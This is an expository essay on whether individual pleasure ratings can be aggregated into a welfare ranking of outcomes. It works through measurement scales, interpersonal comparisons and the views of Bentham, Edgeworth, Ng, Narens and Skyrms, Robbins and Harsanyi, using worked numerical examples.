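# Aggregating individual pleasure judgements into a ranking of outcomes by overall welfare

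## Pleasure judgements, rating scales and welfare orderings

A pleasure judgement is a person's report of how pleasant an outcome is for them, such as moving a slider to rate a burst of heat on the skin or saying that the second yoghurt tasted nicer than the first. Philosophers and economists have long asked whether such reports, gathered from many people, can support a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for everyone taken together. The answer depends partly on what pleasure is and whether anything else matters in a life. It also depends on how one person's rating of 7 compares with another's, and how the two ratings may be combined.

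Pleasure here has the wide sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, which includes "all our feeling good, or happy". Pain or suffering is its equally wide opposite. The encyclopedia also reports John Locke's view that people come to understand both "only by experience", through what they feel in themselves. A pleasure judgement is therefore a first-person report. Ann can say how pleasant the concert was for her, but anyone else who rates her pleasure has to infer the rating from her words, face or behaviour.

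Even first-person reports require a precise question. In *The importance of context*, a study of how relief alters the experience of pain, participants used a slider to answer two questions after each heat stimulus: how they felt about the outcome, given what else could have happened, and how the sensation itself felt, from very painful to very pleasant, with neutral in the middle. A person spared a worse burn could be glad of the outcome while the heat still hurt, so pooling answers to the two questions would mix two different quantities.

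### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

A pleasure judgement can be a rating, a number on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10. According to *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products*, food researchers most often use a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", with 5 as neutral. *Assessment of odor hedonic perception* applies a nine-point scale to smells but numbers it from −4 to +4, so a 7 on the food scale corresponds to +2 on the smell scale. The choice of numbering doesn't change anyone's experience. The paper then subtracts the rating of an unpleasant odour from that of a pleasant one to get a "hedonic range", which is the same under either numbering. Using this difference to measure pleasantness assumes that every step on the scale marks an equal amount of pleasantness, which the labels alone cannot guarantee.

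The other form is a pairwise comparison, a statement of which of two outcomes is more pleasant or better, but not by how much. Consistent comparisons of every pair in a set of outcomes produce a ranking of the set. Ratings also produce a ranking, but the ratings can't be recovered from it, because ratings of 9 and 4 yield the same comparison as ratings of 6 and 5.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that calling one outcome good and another acceptable reports something different from calling them good and terrible, although the order is the same. It adds that these words do not fix how much better good is than acceptable, and that where people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a set of grades from many people carries no more information than their rankings would. For this reason, Morreau and Weymark's *Measurement Scales and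 Welfarist Social Choice* (2016) includes in its definition of a scale both the permitted values in their order and an interpretation that fixes what each value means. For example, pain reports and the Mohs scale of mineral hardness both run from 1 to 10, and only the interpretation distinguishes them.

### Welfare orderings and three simple rules

A welfare ordering ranks outcomes by how good they are for everyone concerned, taken together. For any two outcomes, either one is better or they are tied, and the ordering contains no cycles. A welfare rule, which the technical literature calls a social welfare functional, is a procedure that turns everyone's welfare numbers into a welfare ordering. If uᵢ(x) is the welfare of person i in outcome x, the rule takes the functions u₁, …, uₙ and returns one ranking. Amartya Sen introduced this framework in 1970. It extends Kenneth Arrow's earlier framework,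 in which Arrow had proved that no procedure using only individuals' rankings meets a short list of modest-looking conditions. Anyone who uses pleasantness ratings in a welfare rule assumes that they measure welfare. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, accept this assumption, but their critics dispute it.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal each rate two outcomes, x and y, from 0 to 10.

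| | x | y | Change from y to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Cal | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | +1 |
| Lowest | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The utilitarian sum ranks outcomes by total welfare, so it ranks x above y, by 17 to 16. Majority rule ranks one outcome above another if more people prefer it, so it ranks y above x, by two to one. The worst-off rule, or maximin, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person in each. That person is Ben in x, at 3, and Ann in y, at 4, so this rule also ranks y above x.

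The sum and the majority vote disagree because the three people have unequal amounts at stake. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, when stakes vary, weighting each vote by the voter's stake maximises total welfare in a choice between two options. Ann's stake is 5, Ben's 3 and Cal's 1, so x wins the weighted vote by 5 to 4, the same margin as in the sum. If all three had equal stakes, a plain majority vote would have agreed with the sum.

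### What the numbers carry

All of these verdicts depend on taking the ratings at face value. Whether that is justified depends on how much of the numbers comes from the people and how much from the choice of scale. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the standard test, which is to specify every way of rewriting the numbers that would leave the information unchanged. A statement about welfare is meaningful only if it stays true under all of these rewritings, and a welfare rule must produce the same ranking before and after each one.

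Ordinal numbers convey only order, so we can apply any increasing function to them without losing information. Ann's 9 and 4, for example, could be replaced by 100 and 1. Morreau and Weymark give the example of health surveys, in which people describe their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Analysts usually code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but if the answers are merely ordinal, the codes 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are just as valid. An average using the first set of codes is then no more valid than an average using the second.

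A cardinal scale represents the order of outcomes and the relative size of the differences between them. Each number u can be replaced only by au + b, where a is positive and both a and b are the same for every outcome, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Ann rates y at 4, z at 6 and x at 9, the step from y to z is 2 and the step from z to x is 3. Multiplying her ratings by ten and adding seven changes the steps to 20 and 30, which are still in the ratio of two to three.

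Neither definition so far relates one person to another. Three kinds of comparison do.

A level comparison is a claim that one person is better or worse off than another. For example, uᵢ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y) means that person i in outcome x is at least as well off as person j in outcome y. If Ann's welfare level is 4 in y and Ben's is 3 in x, Ann is better off in y than Ben is in x.

A unit comparison is a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Formally, it gives a value to the ratio of uᵢ(x₁) − uᵢ(y₁) to uⱼ(x₂) − uⱼ(y₂). An example is the claim that Ann's gain from having x instead of y is five thirds the size of Ben's loss.

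A zero comparison is a claim that a person's state is above, at or below a neutral point that means the same for everyone. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, suggests the line between pleasure and pain as a possible neutral point. A zero comparison mentions only one person, but List counts it as a comparison between people because it sorts everyone into the same three groups. On a 0 to 10 scale with neutral at 5, an analyst would first subtract 5 from every rating, so that the sign shows whether the person is above or below neutral.

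The permitted rewritings determine which of these comparisons are meaningful. In the table below, φ is an increasing function and a is a positive number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person.

| Permitted rewriting | Levels | Units | Zero | Safe for the sum or the worst-off rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φᵢ(uᵢ) | no | no | no | neither |
| aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | no | no | no | neither |
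| φᵢ(uᵢ), with φᵢ(0) = 0 | no | no | yes | neither |
| φ(uᵢ) | yes | no | no | worst-off rule |
| auᵢ + bᵢ | no | yes | no | sum |
| auᵢ + b | yes | yes | no | both |
| auᵢ | yes | yes | yes | both |

The fewer the permitted rewritings, the more information the numbers carry. Renumbering the 1–9 scale as −4 to +4 applies auᵢ + b, with a = 1 and b = −5 for everyone. This preserves units and comparisons of levels but moves the zero, which is harmless as long as someone records which rating was neutral.

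Cardinal numbers with separate multipliers, in the second row, don't allow comparisons between people. They fix the size of each person's gains and losses only relative to that person's other gains and losses.

### Changing Ben's numbers

If nothing determines how large one of Ben's points is relative to one of Ann's, we could equally well double his ratings from 3 and 6 to 6 and 12. The 12 exceeds the rating form's maximum of 10, but the new numbers represent amounts of pleasure, which have no such limit. Ben still prefers y, and the ratios between the differences in his ratings are unchanged. But the totals are now 20 for x and 22 for y, so the sum favours y.

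Outcome x can lose its lead even if Ben's points are worth less than twice as much as Ann's or Cal's. If one of Ben's points is worth k of theirs, x leads by 5 − 3k − 1, or 4 − 3k, which is positive only when k is below four thirds. Ranking x higher therefore assumes that Ben's points are less than a third larger than the others'. The ratings that Ann, Ben and Cal gave do not include this comparison of units.

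If we instead keep Ben's unit and add 3 to both his numbers, they become 6 and 9. The totals become 20 and 19, and x still leads by 1. A constant added to both of a person's numbers cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, so the ranking by sum doesn't depend on where anyone's scale begins. The starting point can change the ranking under the worst-off rule, however. The lowest person in x is now Cal, at 5, while the lowest in y is still Ann, at 4, so the top-ranked outcome switches from y to x. Adding any number above 1 to Ben's numbers would cause this switch, as would doubling them, because either change raises his number in x above Ann's 4.

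When only levels are comparable, the sum has its own weakness, because its ranking can change even if every comparison of levels stays the same. Suppose one function, applied to everyone's ratings, turns a 9 into a 7 and leaves 3, 4, 5 and 6 unchanged. The order of the ratings stays the same, and the worst-off rule still favours y by 4 to 3. But x's total falls from 17 to 15, while y's stays at 16, so the sum now ranks y above x. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report the general result that the worst-off rule is available and the sum is not when only levels are comparable, and that both are available when levels and units are comparable.

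Majority rule gives the same result under all of these changes, because every permitted change preserves each person's own order. It needs no comparison between people. However, it gives Ann's difference of 5 no more weight than Cal's difference of 1, and with three or more outcomes the majorities can form a cycle and so fail to produce an ordering.

Zero comparisons also support a crude head-count rule, which prefers the outcome with fewer people below neutral. With neutral at 5, x leaves Ben below neutral and y leaves Ann below it, so the count is tied. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the rule, one person chosen in advance breaks the tie. If Ann's neutral point were really at 4, y would leave nobody below neutral, and the rule would prefer y.

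Each of these rules requires a different kind of information. The sum requires a common unit but not a common starting point. The worst-off rule requires common levels, the head-count rule requires a common neutral point, and majority rule requires only each person's own order. People who disagree about whether x or y is better for Ann, Ben and Cal may be disagreeing morally, about whether to favour the worst off, or about whether a 3 from Ben means the same as a 3 from Ann. No moral principle about the worst off will settle the second question.

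Morreau and Weymark point out that a welfare rule that uses only numbers cannot distinguish a change in how people fare from a change in the scale. In their example, two people have welfare of 40 and 70 in x and of 50 and 50 in y, and society prefers x for its larger total. Then everyone's welfare halves, to 20 and 35 in x and 25 and 25 in y. A society that gives priority to the worst off once anybody falls below some threshold would now prefer y. But if the unit of measurement is also halved, the figures return to 40 and 70 in x and 50 and 50 in y, and a rule that uses only the figures must prefer x again, even though everyone is worse off than before. Morreau and Weymark therefore make the scale an input to the rule. Surveys raise the same problem. If Ben's rating of x rises from 3 to 6 between two surveys, he may enjoy x more, or he may now give higher numbers for the same enjoyment.

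### Four views

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people experience pleasure only from a first-person perspective. This makes comparisons between people harder to defend for pleasure than for most other measures of welfare, such as income or years of schooling.

One response is that pleasures, however hard to measure, are quantities with a common unit, so adding them up gives the right ranking of outcomes. On that view, if the ratings are accurate and share a unit, x ranks higher, by 17 to 16. Sceptics reply that nothing could determine how large Ben's points are relative to Ann's, and that there is no answer to whether Ann's gain outweighs Ben's and Cal's losses.

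Other theorists accept that pleasures may be incomparable but deny that this prevents a welfare ordering, since a rule may rank outcomes using other information, such as each person's own preferences. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) grants that the claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false if read narrowly, but defends a broader version of it. The fourth approach is to collect pleasantness comparisons from many people, fit one shared score to them and rank outcomes by that score, as developers do when they train a reward model on human judgements.

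## The view that pleasures can be measured and added up

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English jurist who wanted a single test for laws and policies, gave systematic form to the view that pleasures add up across people. In 1776 he declared "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" to be the measure of right and wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015). He judged an act by the pleasures it would produce minus the pains, and he valued each pleasure partly by its intensity and duration.

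Bentham had doubts about adding up pleasures. In *Jeremy Bentham*, Binmore (2011) reports that Bentham likened adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears, and called the additivity of happiness a "fictitious postulatum". In a manuscript note reproduced in *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), Bentham wrote that pleasure and pain, unlike money, have no parts that we can number. Although he had no unit to calculate in, he went on calculating because he saw no other rational way to choose between laws.

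### Edgeworth's unit

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit of pleasure, the just perceivable increment, which is the smallest improvement a person can notice. He borrowed the idea from psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. If Ann's bath slowly becomes more pleasant, her pleasure has risen by one unit when she first notices an improvement, and by two units when she notices a further improvement.

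Edgeworth then multiplied the number of steps by the length of time and the number of people. By this measure, a person who spends an hour 6 steps above zero has as much pleasure as three people together who each spend an hour 2 steps above it. *Mathematical Psychics* also describes an imaginary "hedonimeter" that plots a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The area between the curve and the zero line gives their happiness over any period, an idea close to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later moment-by-moment measure. The total for a group is the sum of its members' areas. *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction* gives Edgeworth's formula as ∭ dp dt dn, where p is the degree of pleasure, t is time and n is the number of people. Edgeworth's colleague William Stanley Jevons had written equations for one person's utility but declined to add utility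 up across people.

Edgeworth called the claim that every just perceivable increment of pleasure counts the same "a first principle incapable of proof", but he offered two considerations in its favour. If someone prefers one increment to another, the preferred one must contain more pleasure, and in that case it is at least two increments. He admitted that this was no deduction. The argument also requires a single person who can feel both increments and compare them, so it does not rule out that each of Ben's increments contains as much pleasure as three of Ann's. Ben cannot notice a third of one of his increments, so none of them would ever seem to him to contain more than one.

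Edgeworth directed his second consideration at Jevons, arguing that comparing one's own pleasures at different times already involves the same kind of difficulties as comparing two people's. He granted that we feel our own steps and only infer those of others, but thought that averaging many measurements could make up for the uncertainty. Averaging helps with random errors, but it would not help if Ben's steps were always larger than Ann's.

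### Ng's derivation of the sum

Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist at Monash University, tried to derive what Edgeworth had assumed. His argument in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Ng, 2024) begins with a common-sense comparison of three outcomes: an ordinary day, the same day plus an ant bite, and being thrown into boiling water. The difference between the last two is obviously far larger than the difference between the first two, so preferences have strengths as well as an order. Ng says most people would also agree that the reader's preference for the bite over the boiling water is at least a hundred times stronger than Ng's own preference for avoiding a bite, a unit comparison between two people that would be hard to seriously deny.

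Some pleasures are harder to compare because our judgements are imprecise. In an earlier paper, *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997), Ng points out that we may be unable to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, even though volume is a well-defined quantity. He also holds that pleasure has a natural zero, the state of neither enjoying nor suffering. In his view, the belief that minds can't be compared depends on assuming that each person has a soul, whereas evolution and neurology point to a shared biological basis for feeling.

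None of this supplies a unit. The formal argument is meant to supply one, and it starts from finite sensibility, the fact that people cannot notice very small differences. Two differences that are too small to notice can still add up to a noticeable one. For example, someone who likes two spoons of sugar in coffee may notice no difference between 2 and 1.95 spoons, or between 1.95 and 1.9, and yet prefer 2 to 1.9.

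Ng adds the weak majority preference criterion, which ranks x above y if nobody prefers y and enough people prefer x. If the number of people, s, is even, at least half must prefer x. If s is odd, at least (s − 1)/2 must prefer x, and at least one other person's utility must be no lower in x than in y. Because people can't notice very small differences in utility (finite sensibility), some of those with no preference may be slightly worse off in x.

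The last assumption, continuity, is that overall welfare makes no sudden jumps as individual utilities change. In a population of only Ann and Ben, one person is half the population. If Ann gains one noticeable step and Ben loses slightly less than one, Ann prefers the change and Ben notices nothing, so the change is an improvement by the criterion. If Ann gains slightly less than one step and Ben loses a whole one, the change is a worsening. Both changes can be as close as we like to one in which Ann gains exactly one step and Ben loses exactly one. By continuity, that exchange must leave overall welfare the same.

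In a larger population the criterion speaks only about halves, so Ng isolates two people by making two changes in a row. With four people, and changes just too small to notice as the unit, the argument looks like this:

| | Ann | Cal | Dee | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Net | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each change raises half the group and lowers the other half, so neither affects overall welfare. Together they raise Ann by two units, lower Ben by two and leave Cal and Dee where they were. Similar changes can move units between any two people, whatever their starting levels. If moving units from one person to another never affects overall welfare, outcomes must be ranked by the unweighted sum of everyone's units.

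The majority criterion contributes nearly all of the ethical content. Finite sensibility is a fact about perception and implies nothing about how Ann's steps compare with Ben's. The criterion supplies that comparison by letting the noticed gains of any half of the population outweigh the unnoticed losses of the other half. Someone who thinks that Ben's steps are three times the size of Ann's has reason to reject it, since a loss of 0.9 of a step to Ben would then be as large as a loss of 2.7 steps to Ann. Someone who gives priority to the worst off also has reason to reject it if Ben is miserable and Ann is thriving.

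Ng defends the criterion as weaker than the strong Pareto principle, which ranks x above y whenever somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y. Finite sensibility undermines this defence, because it makes the principle unsafe when stated in terms of preferences. Suppose Ann gains one step while Ben, Cal and Dee each lose 0.9. Nobody notices a loss, so the principle ranks the result above the starting point. If the change is repeated three more times, with a different winner each time, everyone has gained 1 step and lost 2.7, a net loss that everyone can feel.

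Requiring half the group to gain avoids this problem. If two people gain a step while two lose 0.9 of a step, and the pairs then swap roles, all four end up 0.1 of a step better off. This is a good reason to require half rather than a smaller share, but it does not show that one person's step equals another's, because the calculation compares each person's gains only with their own losses. The criterion also cannot be justified by claiming that unfelt losses do not matter, since enough of them add up to a loss that people do feel.

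### Steps or shares of a range

Suppose a change raises Ann's pleasure by 12 noticeable steps and lowers Ben's by 7. Ann has 60 steps between her worst and best states, and Ben has 20.

| | Change in steps | Steps from worst to best | Change as a share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +12 | 60 | +0.20 |
| Ben | −7 | 20 | −0.35 |
| Total | +5 | | −0.15 |

Ng's argument implies that the change increases welfare. Ann gains twelve steps and Ben loses seven. Seven of Ann's steps offset Ben's loss one for one, leaving welfare unchanged, and she gains the other five without loss to anyone. Range normalisation, which adds up gains and losses as shares of each person's range, implies that the change reduces welfare.

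The case for steps is clearest in an extreme example. Suppose Cal has an illness that dulls feeling, so only two noticeable steps separate his worst state from his best. On the shares method, a gain of one step for Cal is half of his range, so it outweighs a gain of 29 steps for Ann, which is slightly less than half of hers. But if the illness had removed Cal's agonies and ecstasies and left his milder feelings as they were, it would be strange for each remaining step to become more important. A person who can feel more has more to gain and lose, and the shares method ignores this difference by giving every range the same length.

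Counting steps also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Edgeworth embraced. He compared distributing goods among people to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency, and concluded that people more capable of pleasure should receive more means and end up with more pleasure. He recommended equal shares only among the equally capable. He also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with a being's place "in the scale of evolution" and applied this to classes of people, on very little evidence. The shares method blocks such conclusions by giving each person's range from worst to best outcome the same weight. That has some appeal as a principle of fairness, but someone who wants to know which outcome contains more pleasure would need a reason to think that the ranges are equal.

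### Whether finer discrimination means more pleasure

Ann may have three times as many steps as Ben because her pleasures and pains cover three times the distance. Or their feelings may cover the same distance and Ann may be better at telling them apart. In the second case, each of Ben's steps is worth three of Ann's, so his loss comes to 21 of her steps and the change lowers the total by 9 of them. The change lowers the total whenever one of Ben's steps is worth more than 12/7 (about 1.7) of Ann's. We can't tell which explanation is right by counting steps, because Ann would have 60 and Ben 20 either way.

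Edgeworth noted that the same rise in temperature may feel different through different organs of the body, and that physicists do not use the smallest noticeable rise as their unit. But he maintained, "not without hesitation", that for pleasure, unlike temperature, we should count what someone feels.

Some versions of the objection fail. A trained taster can distinguish more wines than a novice, but this shows a finer sense of flavour, and Edgeworth and Ng count steps in pleasure. Suppose instead that months of practice in attending to her feelings let Ann distinguish 60 grades of enjoyment where she used to distinguish 20, while her best days feel no better and her worst no worse. By the step count, the distance between her best and worst days has tripled. Here the objection arises within one life and can be stated without raising any puzzle about other minds.

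Ng's own premises make it hard for a defender to answer that a difference in pleasure nobody notices is no difference at all, and that Ann's feelings must therefore have changed along with her ability to tell them apart. In the coffee example, the drinker must enjoy 2 spoons and 1.95 spoons by different amounts, or the two unnoticed differences could not add up to a noticed one. His example of the water containers supports the same conclusion, since poor eyesight does not reduce the volume of water. If pleasure can vary by less than a person notices, the threshold for noticing depends on how well that person detects differences in pleasure, and it may differ from one person to another.

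Ng replies by appealing to the majority criterion. He says that differences large enough to produce a preference in half the population must count as socially more significant than differences too small to produce one in the other half. On this reading, we count steps equally because noticed preferences deserve equal weight, whatever amounts of pleasure underlie them. This position is coherent, but it fits badly with *A Case for Happiness*, where he insists that comparisons between people are judgements of fact and presents the equality of steps as a proposition he has derived from axioms. A principle about what society should prefer can justify weighing Ann's and Ben's steps equally, but it cannot establish that the steps contain equal amounts of pleasure. Ng adds that the comparison has to allow for how long each step lasts.

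The objection is weaker when the numbers of steps differ greatly. If Ann gained 700 steps and Ben lost 7, each of his steps would have to be worth more than a hundred of hers to reverse the result. We can reject a ratio like that without knowing the true one, much as Ng's readers can rank boiling water against an ant bite. When the numbers are closer, such as 12 and 7, counting steps settles little until someone defends a ratio between Ann's steps and Ben's.

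Simon Knutsson doubts that pleasure and suffering have enough structure to be summed. He argues that total amounts would require one scale for everyone, with a common unit and a true zero. But ranking outcomes for a fixed group by their sums requires only the common unit. A rule that didn't need even a common unit would avoid the dispute over steps.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The philosopher Brian Skyrms and the cognitive scientist Louis Narens proposed such a rule in *Measuring the hedonimeter* (2019) and in their 2020 book, *The Pursuit of Happiness*. They keep the meaningful zero but drop the common unit.

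Narens and Skyrms adapt John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method for choices under risk, which infers how much a person values something from the gambles they would exchange for it. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, a review of the book, explain that Narens and Skyrms replace probability with time. An episode is at the neutral level if, whatever its length, it is exactly as good as no episode. Suppose Ben finds an hour of mild pleasure exactly as good as 20 minutes of intense pleasure and 40 minutes at neutral. The mild pleasure is then a third as intense as the other.

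This gives each person a scale with a real zero, on which "twice as pleasant" is meaningful, but the size of the unit is arbitrary. We can multiply Ann's numbers by any positive amount and Ben's by another. Doing so can change which outcome has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product. If Ann starts 20 steps above neutral and Ben 14, the change takes them to 32 and 7.

| | Before | After | Better outcome |
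|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 + 14 = 34 | 32 + 7 = 39 | After |
| Sum, Ben's numbers tripled | 20 + 42 = 62 | 32 + 21 = 53 | Before |
| Product | 20 × 14 = 280 | 32 × 7 = 224 | Before |
| Product, Ben's numbers tripled | 20 × 42 = 840 | 32 × 21 = 672 | Before |

Tripling Ben's numbers triples both products, so their order doesn't change. Whether the product rises or falls depends only on the proportion by which each person's pleasure changes. Ann's pleasure is multiplied by 1.6 and Ben's by 0.5, so the product falls, because 1.6 × 0.5 is less than 1. Doubling anyone's pleasure therefore counts the same as doubling anyone else's, and the same number of extra steps counts for less the more pleasure a person already has. However, the rule depends heavily on where the neutral point is. If Ann had started at 10 and risen to 22, and Ben's numbers were the same, the product would have risen from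 140 to 154.

Browning and Veit describe three limits, all of which Narens and Skyrms acknowledge in some form. One is that the rule cannot handle outcomes that mix pleasure and pain. Two people in pain, at −2 and −3, have a product of +6, which is higher than the product of 5 for two people enjoying themselves at 1 and 5. A single person at neutral reduces the product to zero, however happy everyone else is. Narens and Skyrms treat group pleasure and group pain separately and write that they see "no obvious way" to combine them. Most real policies please some people and hurt others, so the rule cannot rank many of the outcomes that a welfare ordering is meant to compare.

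The rule also cannot compare groups with different members. Adding a person whose pleasure is 2 doubles the product. But in another equally permissible unit, the same pleasure is 0.5, so adding that person halves the product.

The third limit concerns chance. Compare a sure outcome, in which Ann and Ben each have 4, with a coin toss that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Each gets 5 on average from the toss, so both have reason to prefer it. If we average each person's pleasure first and then multiply, the toss wins by 25 to 16. But the product is 9 however the coin lands, so we would be choosing a gamble that is certain to turn out worse by our own rule. If we multiply first and then average, the sure outcome wins by 16 to 9, against the interests of both people. Narens and Skyrms accept that one must give up either coherence or the Pareto principle here, or go back to sums. Adding avoids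 the problem because the toss gives a total of 10 however the coin lands, while the sure outcome gives 8.

Narens and Skyrms suggest that those who want to keep the sum can set the exchange rate by convention. Ann and Ben could deliberate and agree that one of his steps counts as 1.5 of hers. The original change would then be a gain of 1.5 (12 − 10.5). At a rate of 2, it would be a loss of 2 (12 − 14). On their view, neither agreement is truer than the other, and comparisons between people have "a moral status rather than a factual one".

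Browning and Veit find this denial hard to make sense of, because it means that there is no truth about whose experience is more intense, however good our instruments become. They expect similarities in people's anatomy and evolutionary history to ground such truths, and if scientists learn to measure and compare the intensity of people's experiences, the main reason for preferring products to sums will disappear. Browning and Veit do not claim that scientists can do this yet. In 2004 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec announced that neuroscience could already measure feelings directly. Browning and Veit also hope for such measurements, but they call the announcement premature.

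## The view that pleasures in different minds cannot be compared

Unlike Browning and Veit, Jevons saw no way to compare the intensity of different people's feelings. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, quote his remark that one mind's susceptibility to feeling might be "a thousand times greater" than another's. He thought nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling.

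Suppose Ben feels every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly as Ann would in his place. He still prefers y to x and accepts the same gambles, because all his feelings have grown by the same factor. He also still rates x at 3 and y at 6, because he can compare them only with his own feelings.

### Robbins's argument

Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, turned this doubt into a rule about what economists may present as science. In *The Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked a familiar argument for redistribution. According to that argument, the more money people have, the less they value another pound. A pound is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, provided that production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted the premise, which concerns how one person ranks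 different uses of money. But he denied that it shows a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, because we can't compare its value to two people by looking at how each ranks their own uses of money.

He supported this by contrasting two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since A and B may each claim to have more. Testing their blood doesn't help either, because it would measure their blood and not their satisfaction. Introspection "does not enable A to measure what is going on in B's ...", or B to measure what is going on in A's. The objection applies directly to pleasantness ratings, because they are a form of asking. When Ann gives a 9 and Ben gives a 3,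 neither has felt what the other felt.

Robbins conceded that we compare people's satisfactions every day, but he thought these comparisons rest on convention, because the assumptions behind them vary so much between times and places. Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, we could call his view hateful, Robbins wrote, but "we could not show that he was wrong in any objective sense".

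### Unknowable, without factual content, or a value judgement

Robbins held that there is no way to test one person's satisfaction against another's, and that comparing them is "essentially normative". Other sceptics hold that there is no fact about how they compare. These positions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

If comparisons are merely unknowable, Ann's gain from having x instead of y may really be larger than Ben's loss, although nobody can find out. Jevons's thousandfold difference is an example, since he takes it to be real but undiscoverable. If comparisons have no factual content, even a perfect brain scanner could not show whether Ann's gain is larger, because there is no fact to discover. Narens and Skyrms deny that there is such a fact. If comparisons are value judgements, someone who calls Ann's gain larger is recommending that it count for more, and others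 can dispute this as they would dispute a claim about fairness.

Robbins's inference that comparisons are normative because they can't be tested is weak. Nobody can now find out how many fish swam under London Bridge on the first day of 1700, but a guess at the number isn't a value judgement. His point about taxation is stronger. A government that assumes its citizens have equal capacity for satisfaction because it wants to treat them as equals has made a moral choice, even if it calls the assumption a finding. Robbins wrote that he was indignant at being told he had the same capacity for satisfaction as his neighbour, but was perfectly willing to accept the assumption as convenient.

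Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points out that Robbins distinguished comparisons of satisfaction from judgements about what ought to be done. Even if economists could prove that a tax raised total satisfaction, they would need a further premise to conclude that a government should impose it. Robbins thought economists could still speak about ethics. He compared the separation of economics from ethics to that of botany from aesthetics, since botanists can still have opinions about the layout of gardens. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who had belonged to his circle, launched a "new welfare economics" that tried to avoid comparing different people's satisfaction.

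The dispute matters more if the sceptic claims that comparisons are meaningless than if the sceptic claims only that they are unscientific. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little substantive content if we could not sensibly compare different people's utilities at all. Robbins's position was milder. His 1938 comment on the subject does not dismiss comparisons as meaningless, as the online magazine Mises Wire notes. The comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), describes the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender". Someone who compares people's pleasures on moral grounds can still rank outcomes, as long as they don't present the ranking as a scientific result.

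### Other minds

The claim that comparisons are unknowable raises the general philosophical problem of how anyone can know what another person feels. Sevilla (2009) argues in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that economists turned from pleasures to choices partly to escape this problem, because anyone can observe choices, such as what a person orders in a restaurant. The most developed attempt to compare people using their choices scores each person's best option at 1 and worst at 0, and uses their choices between gambles to score everything in between. Sevilla imagines that he and a man called John each have their best option, but that John is depressed and Sevilla is happy. Because the rule considers only their choices, it must count them as equally well off, which is plainly wrong for anyone who cares about pleasure.

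Sevilla adds that choices are not fully observable. When we say that John chose coffee, we assume that he made a mental decision as well as saying the words, which is how we distinguish choosing from sleepwalking. An economist who relies on choices has therefore already drawn conclusions about other minds.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought that such conclusions were respectable and that we could extend them to amounts of satisfaction. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. In deciding which friend should have it, we ask who would enjoy the concert most, and this is a unit comparison. He writes the utility of person i in position A as

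Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

where Aᵢ is the position, including the resources available to the person, and Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that explain why people respond differently. V represents the psychological laws that connect the two, and it is the same for everyone. If Ann loves Mozart and Ben doesn't, this appears in their Rs. We know little about V, so we will often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. But Harsanyi insists that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless.

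V is the same for everyone only by assumption. In an earlier paper quoted by List, Harsanyi argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect that we can observe, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". He knew that no observation could verify this, but thought that scientists always need such principles to choose among hypotheses that fit the same evidence. He also argued that sceptics rely on the same principle when they credit other people with feelings, since no observation rules out that other people are unfeeling robots. Harsanyi thought it illogical to accept that others enjoy a good dinner but deny that they enjoy it about as much as we do, after allowing for differences in taste and health.

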